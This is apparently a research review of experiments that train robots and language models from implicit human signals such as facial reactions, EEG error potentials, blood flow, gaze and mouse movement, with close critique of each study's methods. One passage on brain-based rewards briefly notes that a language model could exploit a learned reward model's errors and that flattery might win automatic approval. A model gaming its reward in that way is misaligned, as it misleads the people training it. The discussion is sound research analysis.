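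Finally, the researchers applied what the network had learned from the taxi to a robot arm that sorted objects for recycling. Fourteen of the original participants had watched the arm, earning $2 for each can it recycled and losing $1 for each wrong item. People seemed to react to whole movements, such as picking up a box and dropping it in the bin, so the researchers averaged the network's outputs over each movement and then across participants. The resulting ranking of eight movements had a correlation of 0.70 with the true ranking (p = 0.034).

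These samples are large enough to show that facial reactions contain some information about reward, at least when people are paying attention and have money at stake, but too small to show how well a product would work. With nine successes in ten, the true success rate among similar people could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%, and the researchers' friends may not be similar to customers. The researchers suspect that the lack of payment made their results worse, so the error could go in either direction. The robot result rests on only eight movements. The faces also belonged to people in the network's training data, so the result tests transfer to a new task but not to a new task and a new person together, which a company selling the robot would need.

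### Earlier studies, in which people performed for the camera

Earlier experiments had produced larger effects, but mostly with people who made facial expressions on purpose. In *Face valuing*, Veeriah, Pilarski and Sutton (2016) had an agent choose a simulated hand's grip for each object. A user pressed a button when the hand did something wrong. One version of the agent also had a webcam view of the user's face, and it learned which expressions tended to come before a button press.

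When every object was new, the agent that could see the user's face needed an average of 137 button presses over 15 grasps, compared with 624 for the agent that couldn't. It had learned to cycle through the grips until the user gave a "go ahead" expression. But there was only one user, whom the researchers had trained and told to be as expressive as possible, using simple and repeatable expressions. By the definitions used here, that is explicit feedback, with a smile in place of a second button. The agent without a camera was also at a disadvantage because it identified objects only by number, so it couldn't apply what it learned about one object to another. In the simplest settings, with only two grips to choose from, the agent without a camera did better than the one that could see the face.

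In *Learning via social awareness*, Jaques, McCleary and colleagues (2018) used facial feedback to improve a model that generates sketches.

*Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Whiteson and colleagues, 2021) reports a much larger study at a science museum in Amsterdam. The researchers asked 561 visitors aged 6 to 72 to train an agent to play a version of the video game Mario by pressing keys to give it positive or negative feedback. A camera recorded the visitors' faces, and a neural network later predicted from each face whether the person had pressed a positive or negative key. The researchers told some visitors that their expressions would also help train the agent, and they added competition for some. The table shows how often the network was right. Guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

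| | No competition | Competition |
|---|---|---|
| Not told to use their faces | 66% | 73% |
| Told to use their faces | 70% | 78% |

People who knew that their expressions counted tended to exaggerate them, which made the expressions easier to read. Competition helped even more, and it seems more relevant to implicit feedback because it made people more expressive without anyone asking them to be. EMPATHIC's payments may have had a similar effect. People watching a robot vacuum have less at stake than these participants, so their faces are probably harder to read.

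Li and colleagues also simulated an agent that learned only from the network's predictions. With the 78% network, it scored around 10, compared with around 20 for an agent that learned from the actual key presses. In the other three conditions, it did only slightly better than an agent trained on random feedback, so a drop in accuracy from 78% to 73% was enough to remove most of the benefit. The 66% condition comes closest to implicit feedback, though even those visitors were deliberately teaching the agent with the keys.

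### Predicting which behaviour people prefer

In all these experiments, the researchers decided what counted as good or relied on what a trainer was deliberately signalling. People given no such goal may want something else. Candon, Chen and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Nonverbal Human Signals Can Help Autonomous Agents Infer Human Preferences*, using an online version of Space Invaders in which each participant played alongside a computer-controlled partner. In one game the partner came over to help while there were still enemies on its own side of the screen, and in the other it came only after clearing its own side. Participants then said which partner they preferred.

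Nobody asked participants to be expressive, and their pay did not depend on the score. Of the 194 people in the final data, 60% preferred late help, 26% preferred early help and 14% had no preference. The researchers had recruited 360 people but excluded the rest for reasons such as poor internet connections and too little usable webcam footage, problems that a product would also have to handle. *Towards Creating Better Interactive Agents* (Candon, 2023) reports that, in the same group's earlier work with the game, how helpful people found the partner depended more on how it came across, for instance how annoying it was, than on how many points it scored for them. An agent that inferred people's preferences from their scores would have missed this.

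Candon and colleagues trained four standard algorithms to predict each person's preference, first from survey answers alone and then with facial and head movements added. They measured performance with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed cases and false alarms. Guessing each preference in proportion to how often it occurred scored 0.33. With survey answers alone, the algorithms scored between 0.50 and 0.52. Adding facial and head movements raised the score to between 0.54 and 0.56 for three algorithms and lowered it from 0.50 to 0.47 for the fourth.

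This is weak evidence that facial data help. For each algorithm, the researchers report the best score among several ways of preparing the data. They describe 4 ways to prepare the survey answers and 20 ways to prepare the facial data, giving up to 80 combinations. The best of 80 scores will tend to be higher than the best of 4, even if the facial data are useless. However, the researchers tuned the algorithms' settings on the survey answers alone, which should favour the surveys.

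The survey was also hard to beat because participants reported in it how much they had liked each partner, which is almost the same as reporting which one they preferred. A product that relied on implicit feedback wouldn't have those answers, so it matters more how well the face predicts preferences by itself, which no condition in the study tests.

### Detecting robot errors in new people

Since 2024, teams in a series of public competitions called ERR@HRI have submitted programs that try to detect from people's reactions whether something has just gone wrong, which is a simpler task than working out what a person prefers. The organisers release recordings of people interacting with robots or watching them. The test recordings always show people who don't appear in the training data, so the competitions are a good check on whether a reaction mapping can work on a stranger.

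The first used recordings of a robot that coached employees in well-being exercises at their workplace. *ERR@HRI 2024 Challenge* (Spitale, Axelsson and colleagues, 2024) provided a baseline program for the teams to beat. The program correctly judged whether the robot was making a mistake 71% of the time. But mistakes took up only about 17% of the test recordings, so a program that never reported one would have been right about 83% of the time. On measures that give equal weight to mistakes and normal behaviour, the baseline did slightly better than chance.

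The next competition covered 42 people talking with a social robot or a voice assistant. In *ERR@HRI 2.0 Challenge*, Cao, Parreira and colleagues (2025) gave their baseline program the users' faces, head movements and voices, and the words spoken. Tested on five new users, it detected 40% of the errors and raised 163 false alarms. The reported figures are consistent with 34 detections out of 86 errors, which would mean that about five in six alarms were false. If the test conversations were of average length, the program raised nearly one false alarm a minute. Two teams did better than the baseline. Users did not react to every error, so no program that relies on reactions could have found them all.

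The 2026 competition supplied raw webcam video from people's homes, where lighting and camera angle varied. In one task, 45 people watched short videos, most of which showed a robot or a person failing at something. Parreira, Spitale and colleagues (2026) report in *ERR@HRI 3.0 Challenge* that their baseline was barely better than chance at detecting from a new person's face whether the video showed a failure. Its accuracy on videos with failures and its accuracy on videos without them averaged 50.4%. In another task, 29 people watched scenes that stopped before the outcome and predicted whether they would end well. Given one clip of someone who expected trouble and one of someone who didn't, the baseline would correctly identify the person who expected trouble about 56% of the time. Three teams beat a baseline in at least one task, but the organisers published only the baselines' scores.

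The tasks may still be possible despite these low scores, since the baselines were simple and people watching a stranger's robot drop something have little reason to react strongly. But programs seem to work better on people they have already seen. For *Why the face?* (2025), Parreira, Bremers and colleagues filmed people's faces from below with a camera worn around the neck. Their error detector outperformed one based on OpenFace and generalised especially well to new recordings of the same people. *Training Models to Detect Successive Robot Errors from Human Reactions* (2025) reports success at detecting repeated errors across different interactions with the same person, but reports no test on new people. EMPATHIC's strongest results have the same limitation. A product might therefore need to be calibrated for each user, and during calibration it would need some other way to determine which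 of its actions were good.

Robots can also compensate for an unreliable detector by asking the user. Stiber, Taylor and Huang (2025), in *Robot Error Awareness Through Human Reactions*, built a robot arm that worked with people on assembly and packing. It flagged a possible error if the user's face looked like a reaction to one for more than half of a four-second window, or if the user said something that might be a response to one. If the robot was moving or had moved within the past three seconds, it paused and asked a question such as "Is everything going according to plan?" Otherwise it ignored the reaction. If the user said that all was well, it became less sensitive for a while.

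The researchers compared this robot with one that relied on users to report errors, with 14 people in each group. The robot that watched and listened detected errors faster, and people rated it more highly as a teammate. It also worked on the packing task, although the researchers had trained its face detector only on reactions to assembly. The experiment tested the whole system, so it doesn't show how much the faces contributed compared with the speech, the check on movement and the questions.

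Reactions outside the laboratory are harder to interpret. Stiber, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Signal or 'Noise'*, left a coffee-making robot in a university hallway for about three weeks and recorded 49 people using it. The robot sometimes forgot the cup or failed to press the button. People laughed at 35% of its errors, but in 33% of interactions they also laughed at some point while it was working normally. Since interactions lasted more than five minutes on average, laughter may still have been more frequent just after errors. People also reacted to their phones, to passers-by and to each other. Groups gave off more signals than individuals, both relevant and irrelevant. A household robot may therefore get too few signals from a person alone and too many irrelevant ones from a family.

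### Do faces reveal emotions, and does it matter?

One could object that all this work depends on a mistaken view of faces. Candon and colleagues cite psychologists who dispute whether particular facial expressions communicate particular emotions universally, including Barrett and co-authors in their 2019 review, *Emotional expressions reconsidered*. On this view, one has to know the context to interpret an expression, so a robot that sees a smile and concludes that its owner is happy will often be wrong.

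EMPATHIC avoids part of this objection because it maps facial movements to reward without identifying emotions. According to Knox and his co-authors, one earlier system classified faces with an existing emotion classifier and converted each emotion into feedback by a fixed rule, and several others treated every smile as approval. The EMPATHIC network had no such rule, so if smiles are uninformative, as they largely were in the taxi recordings, it can learn to ignore them and use frowns and nods instead. A frown can be informative whether the person is angry, disappointed or concentrating, so long as she frowns more often after losses.

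This reply seems right, but the objection can be restated without mentioning emotions. If the meaning of an expression depends on context, then so does its relationship to reward, and a mapping learned in one context may fail in another. EMPATHIC is especially vulnerable because its input doesn't include the task. The robot-arm experiment suggests that some of the relationship holds across tasks, but the context changed less than the task did, since the same people were again watching attentively for pay.

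The Space Invaders study gives some support to the restated objection. For all four algorithms, the best predictions came from models that combined facial movements with information about the game, the player or both, and the highest F1 score was 0.60. This isn't conclusive, because the additional information may have improved the predictions without helping to interpret the faces.

A mapping that relies on context specific to one game can't be reused on another task. The robot arm that Stiber and colleagues built suggests a compromise, which is to consider whether the robot has just moved. That information is available in almost any physical task, and it rules out many irrelevant reactions. Asking the person provides more context. Candon proposes that agents use facial reactions mainly to decide when to ask for explicit feedback, so that misreading a face would briefly annoy the user rather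 than teach the agent the wrong lesson. But a robot that asked a question at every alarm from the 2025 competition's baseline would interrupt its user about once a minute, usually for no reason.

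## Laboratory experiments with brain signals

### From a brain response to a reward

When a person notices a robot making a mistake, her brain tends to respond even if her face doesn't show it. The response, called an error-related potential (ErrP), is a brief dip in the voltage at her scalp. In *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning using EEG-based Implicit Human Feedback*, Xu, Agarwal and colleagues (2020) argue that ErrPs are a convenient source of feedback. People produce them without trying, and similar responses follow errors that people see, hear or feel, so an agent may not need to learn a new signal for every task.

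Researchers record ErrPs with electroencephalography (EEG), which measures the brain's electrical activity through small metal discs on the scalp. The dip shows up clearly in an average of many recordings, but a single recording is very noisy. An agent needs feedback on one particular action, so researchers train a decoder to classify single recordings:

1. A person watches an agent do a task in which the researchers know the right actions, and a computer notes the time of each action.
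2. The researchers cut out the stretch of EEG around each action. Xu and colleagues used stretches of 0.8 seconds.
3. They label each stretch by whether the action was wrong, and train a classifier on the labelled stretches.
4. Given a new stretch, the classifier outputs $p$, its estimate of the probability that the person saw an error.

Kim, Shin and Lee (2025), in *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, convert this probability into a reward with the formula

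$$r = 1 - p$$

An action followed by $p = 0.9$ earns a reward of 0.1, and one followed by $p = 0.2$ earns 0.8. Many of these rewards will be wrong, but the mistakes can average out. If $p$ averages 0.7 after bad actions and 0.3 after good ones, good actions earn 0.4 more on average. This difference is the $\Delta\phi$ from the theory of interaction-grounded learning, and the agent can learn from the signal only if the difference isn't zero.

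An ErrP indicates that someone noticed an error, which is much narrower than a preference. The vacuum owner may prefer a clean kitchen to a clean bedroom without thinking it is an error to clean the bedroom first. The reward is also close to 1 whether she liked the action, didn't care about it, or missed a mistake because she was reading a message.

$p$ measures the decoder's confidence, not how bad an error was, so the agent would be penalised more for a small slip that produces a clear signal than for a broken vase that produces an unclear one. Confidence and severity may be somewhat related. In a maze game, Xu and colleagues' decoder recognised 77% of the errors in which the agent moved to a wrong square and 72% of those in which it wrongly stayed put. They take this as support for the idea that some errors matter more to people and produce a stronger response, but a wrong move is also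 easier to see than a failure to move.

### People watching an agent play simple games

The idea of training robots on error signals from the brain goes back to at least 2010, but the early tasks had only a handful of states and two actions. To try something harder, Xu and colleagues had five people silently watch a program play three games on a grid. In the first, a cursor moved left or right towards a target. In the second, a cart caught falling eggs, and in the third, the program had to find its way through a maze. The program acted every 1.5 seconds.

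The researchers scored each decoder by how often it gave a randomly chosen wrong action a higher error probability than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing scores 50%. Decoders trained and tested on the same game averaged 77% for the cursor, 83% for the eggs and 89% for the maze. A decoder trained on the egg game still scored 81% on the maze, but one trained on the cursor game scored only 69%. Transfer between games matters because a decoder is of little use if training it requires knowing the right actions in the task the agent has to learn.

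Getting feedback on every action while the agent trained would have taken about 2,070 brain responses per person, or 52 minutes of watching at 1.5 seconds each. Xu and colleagues also report results for this approach, but their sessions lasted less than 15 minutes per game, so those results probably used stored recordings.

In the researchers' main method, people watched 10 or 20 complete games before the agent began training. A search program generated the games, mixing sensible moves with exploration. The researchers decoded a label for each move from the watcher's brain signals and fitted a model of how the watcher would play, assuming that people usually approve of moves they would make themselves. They used this model to add an extra reward to the game's own reward for reaching the target. With 20 games, the method needed about 506 responses per person, which fits into 13 minutes. The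 researchers report that the agent learned 2.25 times as fast as one without brain signals.

They also made the extra reward fade. Its weight in training episode $e$ was

$$3e^{-e/80}$$

where the $e$ being raised to a power is the usual mathematical constant. (The weight starts at 3, falls to 1.1 after 80 episodes and is 0.15 after 240.) The agent learned more slowly when they left the fading out. One likely reason is that false alarms become a bigger problem as an agent improves. On average, the decoder recognised 73% of wrong moves and 70% of right ones, in a table that lists 12 people although the paper describes recruiting five. If 20 moves in 100 are wrong, it raises about 15 correct alarms and 24 false ones. Once only 5 in 100 are wrong, it raises about 4 correct alarms and 28 or 29 false ones.

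Asking people to press a key might be simpler. Xu and colleagues had online workers label moves in a similar maze as right or wrong. At 1.5 seconds per move, the workers correctly labelled 74% of right moves but only 53% of wrong ones, even after the researchers excluded the quarter who had labelled less than half the moves. At half a second per move, they caught 22% of the wrong ones. The decoder therefore detected errors better than the workers did. However, the comparison favours EEG because the workers were anonymous and at home while the EEG volunteers were in a laboratory, and because few products need a verdict every 1.5 seconds. For slower tasks, a button may well be more accurate as well as cheaper.

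### A robot arm trained on replayed recordings

Kim, Shin and Lee moved from grid games to a simulated robot arm in July 2025. The arm had to pick up a can and carry it to a goal without hitting a lemon, a cereal box, a bottle or a loaf of bread. They compared three rewards. The sparse reward was positive only when the agent completed the task, and it penalised collisions. The dense reward added hand-designed rewards for staying close to an ideal path. The EEG reward combined $1 - p$ with signals from the task such as successes and collisions. The table shows the fraction of attempts that succeeded, with the reported spread.

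| Reward | First third of training | Middle third | Last third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.01 ± 0.05 | 0.00 ± 0.00 |
| EEG | 0.02 ± 0.12 | 0.17 ± 0.30 | 0.39 ± 0.39 |
| Dense | 0.06 ± 0.18 | 0.25 ± 0.41 | 0.54 ± 0.45 |

Kim and colleagues describe the EEG agents as comparable to the dense ones. The EEG agents succeeded about 72% as often on average, but the spreads are so wide that averages are a poor summary. If the spreads are standard deviations, 0.45 is close to the largest value possible for a success rate that averages 0.54, which would mean that many of the trained agents succeeded nearly every time and many others almost never did.

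Nobody was watching the arm, which makes these results less impressive. While the simulated arm trained, Kim and colleagues replayed brain signals recorded from 12 people watching a different robot, in an experiment that Ehrlich and Cheng published in 2019. The decoders did fairly well. Researchers trained each one on 11 people and tested it on the twelfth, and most were right 70% to 90% of the time. That is much better than the baseline programs in the ERR@HRI competitions did on the faces of people they hadn't been trained on, although all 12 people here had taken part in the same experiment.

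The replay is meaningful only if the recordings match what the simulated arm is doing. When the arm brushes past the bottle, some rule has to determine whether the decoder receives a recording of a person who saw an error or of one who didn't. In July, Kim and colleagues wrote that they fed the decoder "time-aligned epochs", meaning stretches of EEG. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (Kim, Shin and Jang, 2025), a follow-up that November, describes streaming the stretches "sequentially". *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (Kim, 2025), a master's thesis, repeats the July results and the statement that the EEG was replayed. None of the three gives a rule for matching recordings to events in the simulation.

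The recordings may have played in a fixed order whatever the arm did. The reward would then carry no information about the arm's actions, and $\Delta\phi$ would be zero. It would be hard to explain why success rose from 0.00 to 0.39, unless random rewards helped by changing how the agent explored.

The other possibility is that a program picked an error recording whenever the arm did something wrong and an ordinary recording otherwise, which would explain the improvement. But then the researchers' own rule would have decided what counted as wrong, and the brain recordings would only have determined how often the reward was mistaken. The experiment would still be useful for testing whether an agent can learn despite the mistakes that real decoders make, but it wouldn't test whether an agent can learn what people want.

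The July results seem to fit the second possibility better, while the wording of the November paper suggests the first. A simple control would help to settle the matter: shuffle the recordings, or replace $p$ with random numbers, and see whether the agent still improves. Neither paper reports one. Kim and colleagues emphasise that their method helped even for people whose brain signals were hard to decode, and they present this as robustness. It could also be a warning sign, since a benefit that barely depends on the quality of the signal may not come from the signal. (They do add that better decoders generally went with better results.)

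On either reading, the experiment can't show that the arm learned people's implicit preferences. The EEG agents took less direct paths than the dense ones, scoring 0.59 against 0.74 on a measure of efficiency where 1 is ideal. Kim and colleagues say this is to be expected, because the goal was to match the user's preferences, not to find the shortest path. They suggest, plausibly, that people like a robot to keep its distance from obstacles. But no user had reacted to any of these paths, so the detours can't be evidence of what a user preferred. Xu and colleagues' study is stronger here. Their volunteers didn't watch the learning agent either, but they watched moves in the same maze it had to solve, so each brain response could be matched to a particular move.

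### How much weight to give the signal

An agent that learns from both brain signals and task rewards needs a rule for combining them. The November paper uses

$$r_{\text{total}} = r_{\text{env}} + \alpha\,(0.5 - p)$$

where $r_{\text{env}}$ is the sparse reward and $\alpha$ is the weight on the brain signal. In July, Kim and colleagues had tried weights of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7, and 0.7 gave the best results. In November they tried weights from 0.1 to 0.5, and 0.3 came out best, with a success rate of 0.37 ± 0.45. The sparse reward alone reached 0.22 ± 0.38. At a weight of 0.5 success fell to 0.14 ± 0.32, below what the agent achieved with no brain signal at all.

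The two best weights aren't directly comparable. Training lasted 250,000 steps in November instead of 150,000, which may be why the sparse reward no longer failed completely. The formula had also changed from $1 - p$ to $0.5 - p$. When the decoder can't tell whether the person saw an error ($p = 0.5$), the old formula gives the agent a reward of 0.5 and the new one gives it 0. Subtracting 0.5 from the reward at each step doesn't change which behaviour is best if every episode has the same length, but if success ends the episode, the old formula can reward an agent for taking longer to succeed.

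Kim and colleagues suggest that too large a weight amplifies the noise in the brain signals and makes the arm overcautious. The agents with a weight of 0.5 did have the fewest collisions, averaging 1.86 against 2.54 for the sparse reward, but this difference means little because the spreads were about 15 and 9.

Researchers also don't agree on how the weight should change during training. In July, Kim and colleagues proposed starting low and raising it, so that the agent explores freely at first. Xu and colleagues started high and lowered it, and tested this against a constant weight. The approach Xu and colleagues took seems safer, given how false alarms accumulate. In all these experiments, the researchers could compare weights because they knew which attempts had succeeded. A company whose product learned from brain signals would need some other measure of success before it could choose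 a weight.

### An image generator with a person in the loop

Live feedback avoids the matching problem because the person reacts to what the agent has just done. Robotics researchers have worked on real-time error detection for some time. Kim and colleagues cite a 2020 study by DelPreto and colleagues, who combined brain and muscle signals to supervise robots.

More recently, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation*, built an interface intended for people who can't easily speak or type, such as those with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS). They first recorded EEG from ten healthy volunteers, who each read 130 prompts, looked at an image generated from each one, and pressed a button for "satisfied" or "unsatisfied". Volunteers rated the images twice, and the researchers discarded any that a volunteer rated differently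 the second time. Their best decoder, already trained on a large collection of other people's EEG, predicted the rating correctly 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The decoder used only EEG from 2.3 to 0.3 seconds before the button press, so it is less likely to have been detecting preparations to move a finger. Satisfaction is also closer to a preference than a noticed error is. However, the volunteers knew they had to judge every image and were about to give an answer. Their brain signals may therefore reflect a deliberate judgment, and someone who merely glances at a picture might not produce them.

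In the interface, the user looks at an image while the decoder estimates the probability that she is satisfied. If the probability is at least 50%, the program keeps the image. Otherwise, a second AI model criticises the image and rewrites the prompt, and the generator makes a new image, up to five times. The generator's parameters never change, so the user's brain signals during one request don't affect the next.

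Five people tested the interface with seven image generators and marked by hand whether the final image satisfied them. With GPT-4o's image generator, the success rate rose from 65% for the first image to 92% for the last. With Stable Diffusion XL, a weaker open model, it rose from 3% to 28%.

Zhang and colleagues did not test what happens if the prompt is rewritten without EEG, so it's unclear how much the brain signals contributed. A rough calculation helps. Suppose that rewriting achieved nothing, and each new GPT-4o image just had the same 65% chance of satisfying the user. A decoder that is right 81% of the time would still lift the final success rate to about 89%, because it would usually stop at a good image and reject a bad one. The same calculation for Stable Diffusion XL gives only about 10%, so there the rewriting probably did much of the work. (The calculation assumes that each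 image is a fresh draw, which is generous, since a generator that miscounts ice cubes once will probably do it again.)

The EEG could be useful, but only as a stop signal. The model that rewrites the prompt receives the prompts and the image but no brain data, so it has to infer what the user disliked. Zhang and colleagues' claim that the EEG supplies "a consistent optimization gradient" that guides the model towards subtle corrections therefore seems wrong. A stop signal that is right four times in five could still be valuable to someone who can't press a button, but anyone else can give the same signal by pressing one, without wearing a headset.

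### Blood flow and degrees of failure

ErrP decoders distinguish errors from everything else. In *Mapping Neural Signals to Agent Performance*, Santaniello, Sassaroli and colleagues (2025) looked for a more graded signal. They used functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS), which shines infrared light through the forehead to track changes in blood flow in the front of the brain. Twenty-five people aged 19 to 27 either watched or controlled a robot arm, a lunar lander or the bird in the game Flappy Bird. When people watched, the agent played well at first but had roughly a 30% chance of starting to play badly.

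The researchers scored each action by how far it differed from the choices of ten near-optimal programs, then trained standard algorithms to predict the score from blood flow. One of the better algorithms had an F1 score of 77% when separating good play from bad, and 72% when separating good, poor and worst-case play. The small drop suggests that blood flow may carry some information about how badly an agent is doing. In the facial recordings from EMPATHIC, by contrast, single gestures looked much the same after small and large losses.

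The near-optimal programs defined good play, so the study provides no evidence about cases where a person wants something other than what those programs do. Blood flow also takes about five to seven seconds to respond, and in that time a lunar lander can make many decisions, any of which might have caused the change. Santaniello and colleagues found that most of their models worked poorly on new people and new tasks. They have not yet trained an agent on these signals, and list that as future work.

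### A proposal to train large models on brain data

Donoso (2026), in *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, proposes going much further, though without any experiments. Donoso, who works at Ouroboros Neurotechnologies in Lausanne, suggests recording the brains of RLHF annotators while they judge a language model's answers, and adding the result to the score that training maximises. For an answer $y$ to a given prompt, the score would be

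$$r(y) + \alpha B(y) - \beta\, g(y)$$

Here $r$ is an ordinary reward model, $B$ is a number derived from activity in brain regions that respond to value, and $\alpha$ is the weight on $B$. The log ratio $g$ is the same as in DPO, so the last term penalises the model for drifting too far from a frozen reference model. Only the $B$ term is new, since standard RLHF already uses the first and last terms.

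The argument for adding $B$ is that a rating leaves out most of what went on in the annotator's head. Two annotators may both choose answer A, one confidently and the other after struggling to decide. If brain signals could distinguish these cases, engineers could give the confident choice more weight. This seems like the most promising version of the idea, because the brain data would help interpret a deliberate judgment without replacing it. It would still have to work better than asking annotators how sure they are, which is cheaper.

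Using $B$ itself as a reward is riskier. During training, a language model writes far more answers than anyone could read in a scanner, so engineers would have to predict $B$ for most of them. The predictor would be a second reward model, with its own errors for the language model to exploit. Some of these brain responses are also automatic, which Donoso considers an advantage because he thinks it makes them more objective than ratings. But an annotator's brain may respond positively to flattery that she would mark down after a moment's thought, and her rating is then the better guide to what she wants.

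## Experiments with gaze and mouse movement while people read AI answers

People move their eyes and usually a mouse as they read a chatbot's answers, and an agent might learn from these movements without anyone wearing a headset. A website can log mouse movements with no extra equipment, and software can use a webcam to estimate roughly where someone is looking. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) recorded both signals and used them to train language models.

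### How paid workers read two answers

The researchers recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where workers do small tasks for pay. Workers picked Wikipedia topics they wanted to know more about and asked at least three questions on each. In the side-by-side version, two language models, drawn at random from DeepSeek V3, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B, answered every question. The worker had to state which answer was better before asking the next question. About ten times a second, the website logged the mouse's position and the webcam software's estimate of where the worker was looking.

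The researchers removed 24 of the 83 workers, mainly for weak summaries of what they had read. The resulting dataset, IFLLM, covers 59 people and includes 695 side-by-side comparisons. In another version of the task, workers saw one answer at a time.

The mouse followed the eyes only loosely when an answer was short, but the two were strongly correlated when it was long, because workers had to put the mouse on the text box to scroll. Mouse position therefore shows roughly how far someone has read in a long answer, but may show little about a short one. Some workers read steadily to the end, others kept going back, and a few barely read the answer at all.

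### Predicting which answer a worker preferred

Chang and colleagues turned each recording into well over a hundred features. These included how long the worker spent on each answer, the furthest character reached, and the average position in the text during each of 20 time windows. They computed nearly all of the features separately for gaze and mouse movement, and also included the lengths of the question and answers.

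They then trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree applies a series of yes/no tests, such as whether the worker spent longer on the left answer than on the right. They split the comparisons into five parts, trained the forest on four and tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until they had tested it on every part.

The forest predicted 64% of the workers' choices. Reward models that used only the text predicted about 55%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, asked to pick the better answer without any training on these choices, predicted 53%. Time spent on an answer was among the most useful features. The further workers had read into an answer, the more likely they were to prefer it.

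The 64% is probably too high. The researchers trained a forest on all the data and kept only the 50 features it relied on most. With so many features and only 695 comparisons, some features will match the workers' choices by chance. Because the selection also used the parts of the data meant for testing, it favoured features that matched by chance there too. A forest that used every feature avoided this problem and was right 61% of the time. Useless features can make a forest less accurate, so that figure could be slightly too low, and the true accuracy is likely between the two. With 695 comparisons, each figure also has a margin of error of nearly 4 percentage points.

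Chang and colleagues don't report keeping each worker's comparisons together when they split the data for training and testing. Since 27 people did 80% of the tasks, the forest was probably trained on other recordings of most of the people it was tested on. It may do worse on people who weren't in its training data, as the face-reading programs did.

### Training language models on the predictions

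The researchers next used the predictions to train eight language models of 1 to 4 billion parameters. They first trained each model to imitate the recorded answers. They then applied DPO to the side-by-side pairs, using the workers' own statements, a text-only reward model, or a forest to determine the preferred answer in each pair. GPT-4.1 mini scored each model's answers to 300 other questions on a scale of 1 to 10, before and after DPO.

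| Source of the preference labels | Match with workers' stated choices | Average gain in score |
|---|---|---|
| Workers' own statements | 100% by definition | 0.11 |
| Text-only reward model | 55% | 0.12 |
| Forest with gaze features | 61% | 0.11 |
| Forest with mouse features | 63% | 0.35 |
| Forest with mouse and gaze features | 64% | 0.19 |

The forest with mouse features disagreed with the workers on more than a third of the pairs, yet its labels produced three times the gain of the workers' own labels. The leak in the feature selection can't easily explain this, because it would have moved the forest's labels closer to the workers' labels, which produced one of the smallest gains.

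Chang and colleagues attribute the result to the lack of confidence scores in the workers' labels. A forest outputs a probability, so they could use a version of DPO that gives more weight to confident labels. The workers stated only which answer they preferred, so the researchers used ordinary DPO for their labels. This makes the comparison unfair to the workers, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the text-only model's labels also came with confidence scores and produced a gain of only 0.12.

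That 0.12 is suspicious because the labels behind it were only slightly more accurate than chance. The DPO stage also trained the model further to imitate whichever answer the label favoured. All the recorded answers came from much stronger models, so this extra imitation might raise the score by about 0.1 even with random labels. In that case, the workers' preferences contributed almost nothing that the judge could detect. Training on random labels would test this, but the researchers report no such control.

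The judge, GPT-4.1 mini, may also have different tastes from the workers. It wasn't tested on predicting their choices, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 was, and it barely beat guessing. If GPT-4.1 mini would have done no better, training a model to suit the workers might not raise the score the judge gives it. The workers compared answers from strong models that were close in quality, though, and a judge may be more reliable on answers from small models, which make more obvious mistakes. But some of the test questions were unclear because the researchers had separated them from their conversations. One was "What is her most important role?", with no indication of who "she" was.

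Shorter answers don't explain the mouse result. After DPO, the average answer length of the models trained on mouse features fell from 229 to 203, but the models trained on gaze features wrote equally short answers and gained only 0.11.

### Whether gaze made the training worse

Adding gaze improved the forest's predictions but nearly halved the gain from training. Chang and colleagues think the forest overfitted noise in the gaze data, and that this especially hurt the models' longer answers. Webcams do produce noisy gaze data. De Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) avoided them in their study of annotators, *Tracing How Annotators Think*, because a webcam's frame rate and calibration are usually too poor to capture the small eye movements of reading.

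However, there may be no effect to explain. The forest with both signals correctly predicted only about 10 more of the 695 choices than the forest with mouse features alone. In the training results, mouse features alone did better for five of the eight language models and worse for three. Two models, OLMo2 1B and Qwen3 1.7B, account for most of the gap. Across the other six, the average gains were 0.27 and 0.21. Each average has a reported standard error of about 0.05, which probably doesn't include variation between training runs.

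The advantage of mouse features over the workers' stated preferences is more consistent, appearing in seven of the eight models. The comparison still needs to be repeated with the same version of DPO for both types of feedback.

Human raters checked only a small part of these results, comparing answers from one model, Llama 3.2 3B, to 30 questions. They searched the internet to check a claim in each answer. They rated the model trained on mouse and gaze features 0.38 points higher than the same model before DPO, mainly because its answers were more relevant and factual. The rating for the model trained with text-only labels fell by 0.41 in one of the paper's tables and by 0.05 in another, apparently because someone copied a figure from the wrong row. Nobody rated the models trained on mouse features alone, so their gain of 0.35 is based only on GPT-4.1 mini's ratings.

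### Reading in order to rate

IFLLM's workers knew they would have to choose between the answers, which probably made them read both more carefully than a chatbot user would. Some features also cover the whole recording, including the time workers spent marking their preferences. Those features may partly reflect the act of choosing, which wouldn't happen in a product that doesn't ask users to choose.

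Most chatbots also show one answer at a time, and the signals were much less informative about quality in that setting. When the forest predicted a worker's rating of a single answer on a five-point scale, it explained only about 5% of the variation, partly because workers rarely changed their rating within a session. When it instead predicted whether the current answer was better than the previous one, it was right 63% of the time, compared with 52% for a text-only model. But that test used only 248 comparisons, so its margin of error is about 6 points.

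The forest also can't score an answer until somebody has read it. During training, developers would have to show each new batch of answers to users, or train another model to predict the forest's scores from text. Mouse movement is at least easy to collect in a live product, like the other behavioural data that companies already log.

### What laboratory eye-tracking adds

Reading time is still hard to interpret even when better equipment removes some of the noise. In *OASST-ETC Dataset* (Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025), 24 people read pairs of chatbot answers in a laboratory while an eye tracker recorded their gaze 60 times a second. They read the two answers one after the other, then picked one. Across 326 pairs, people spent slightly longer per word on the worse answers and looked at each word more often.

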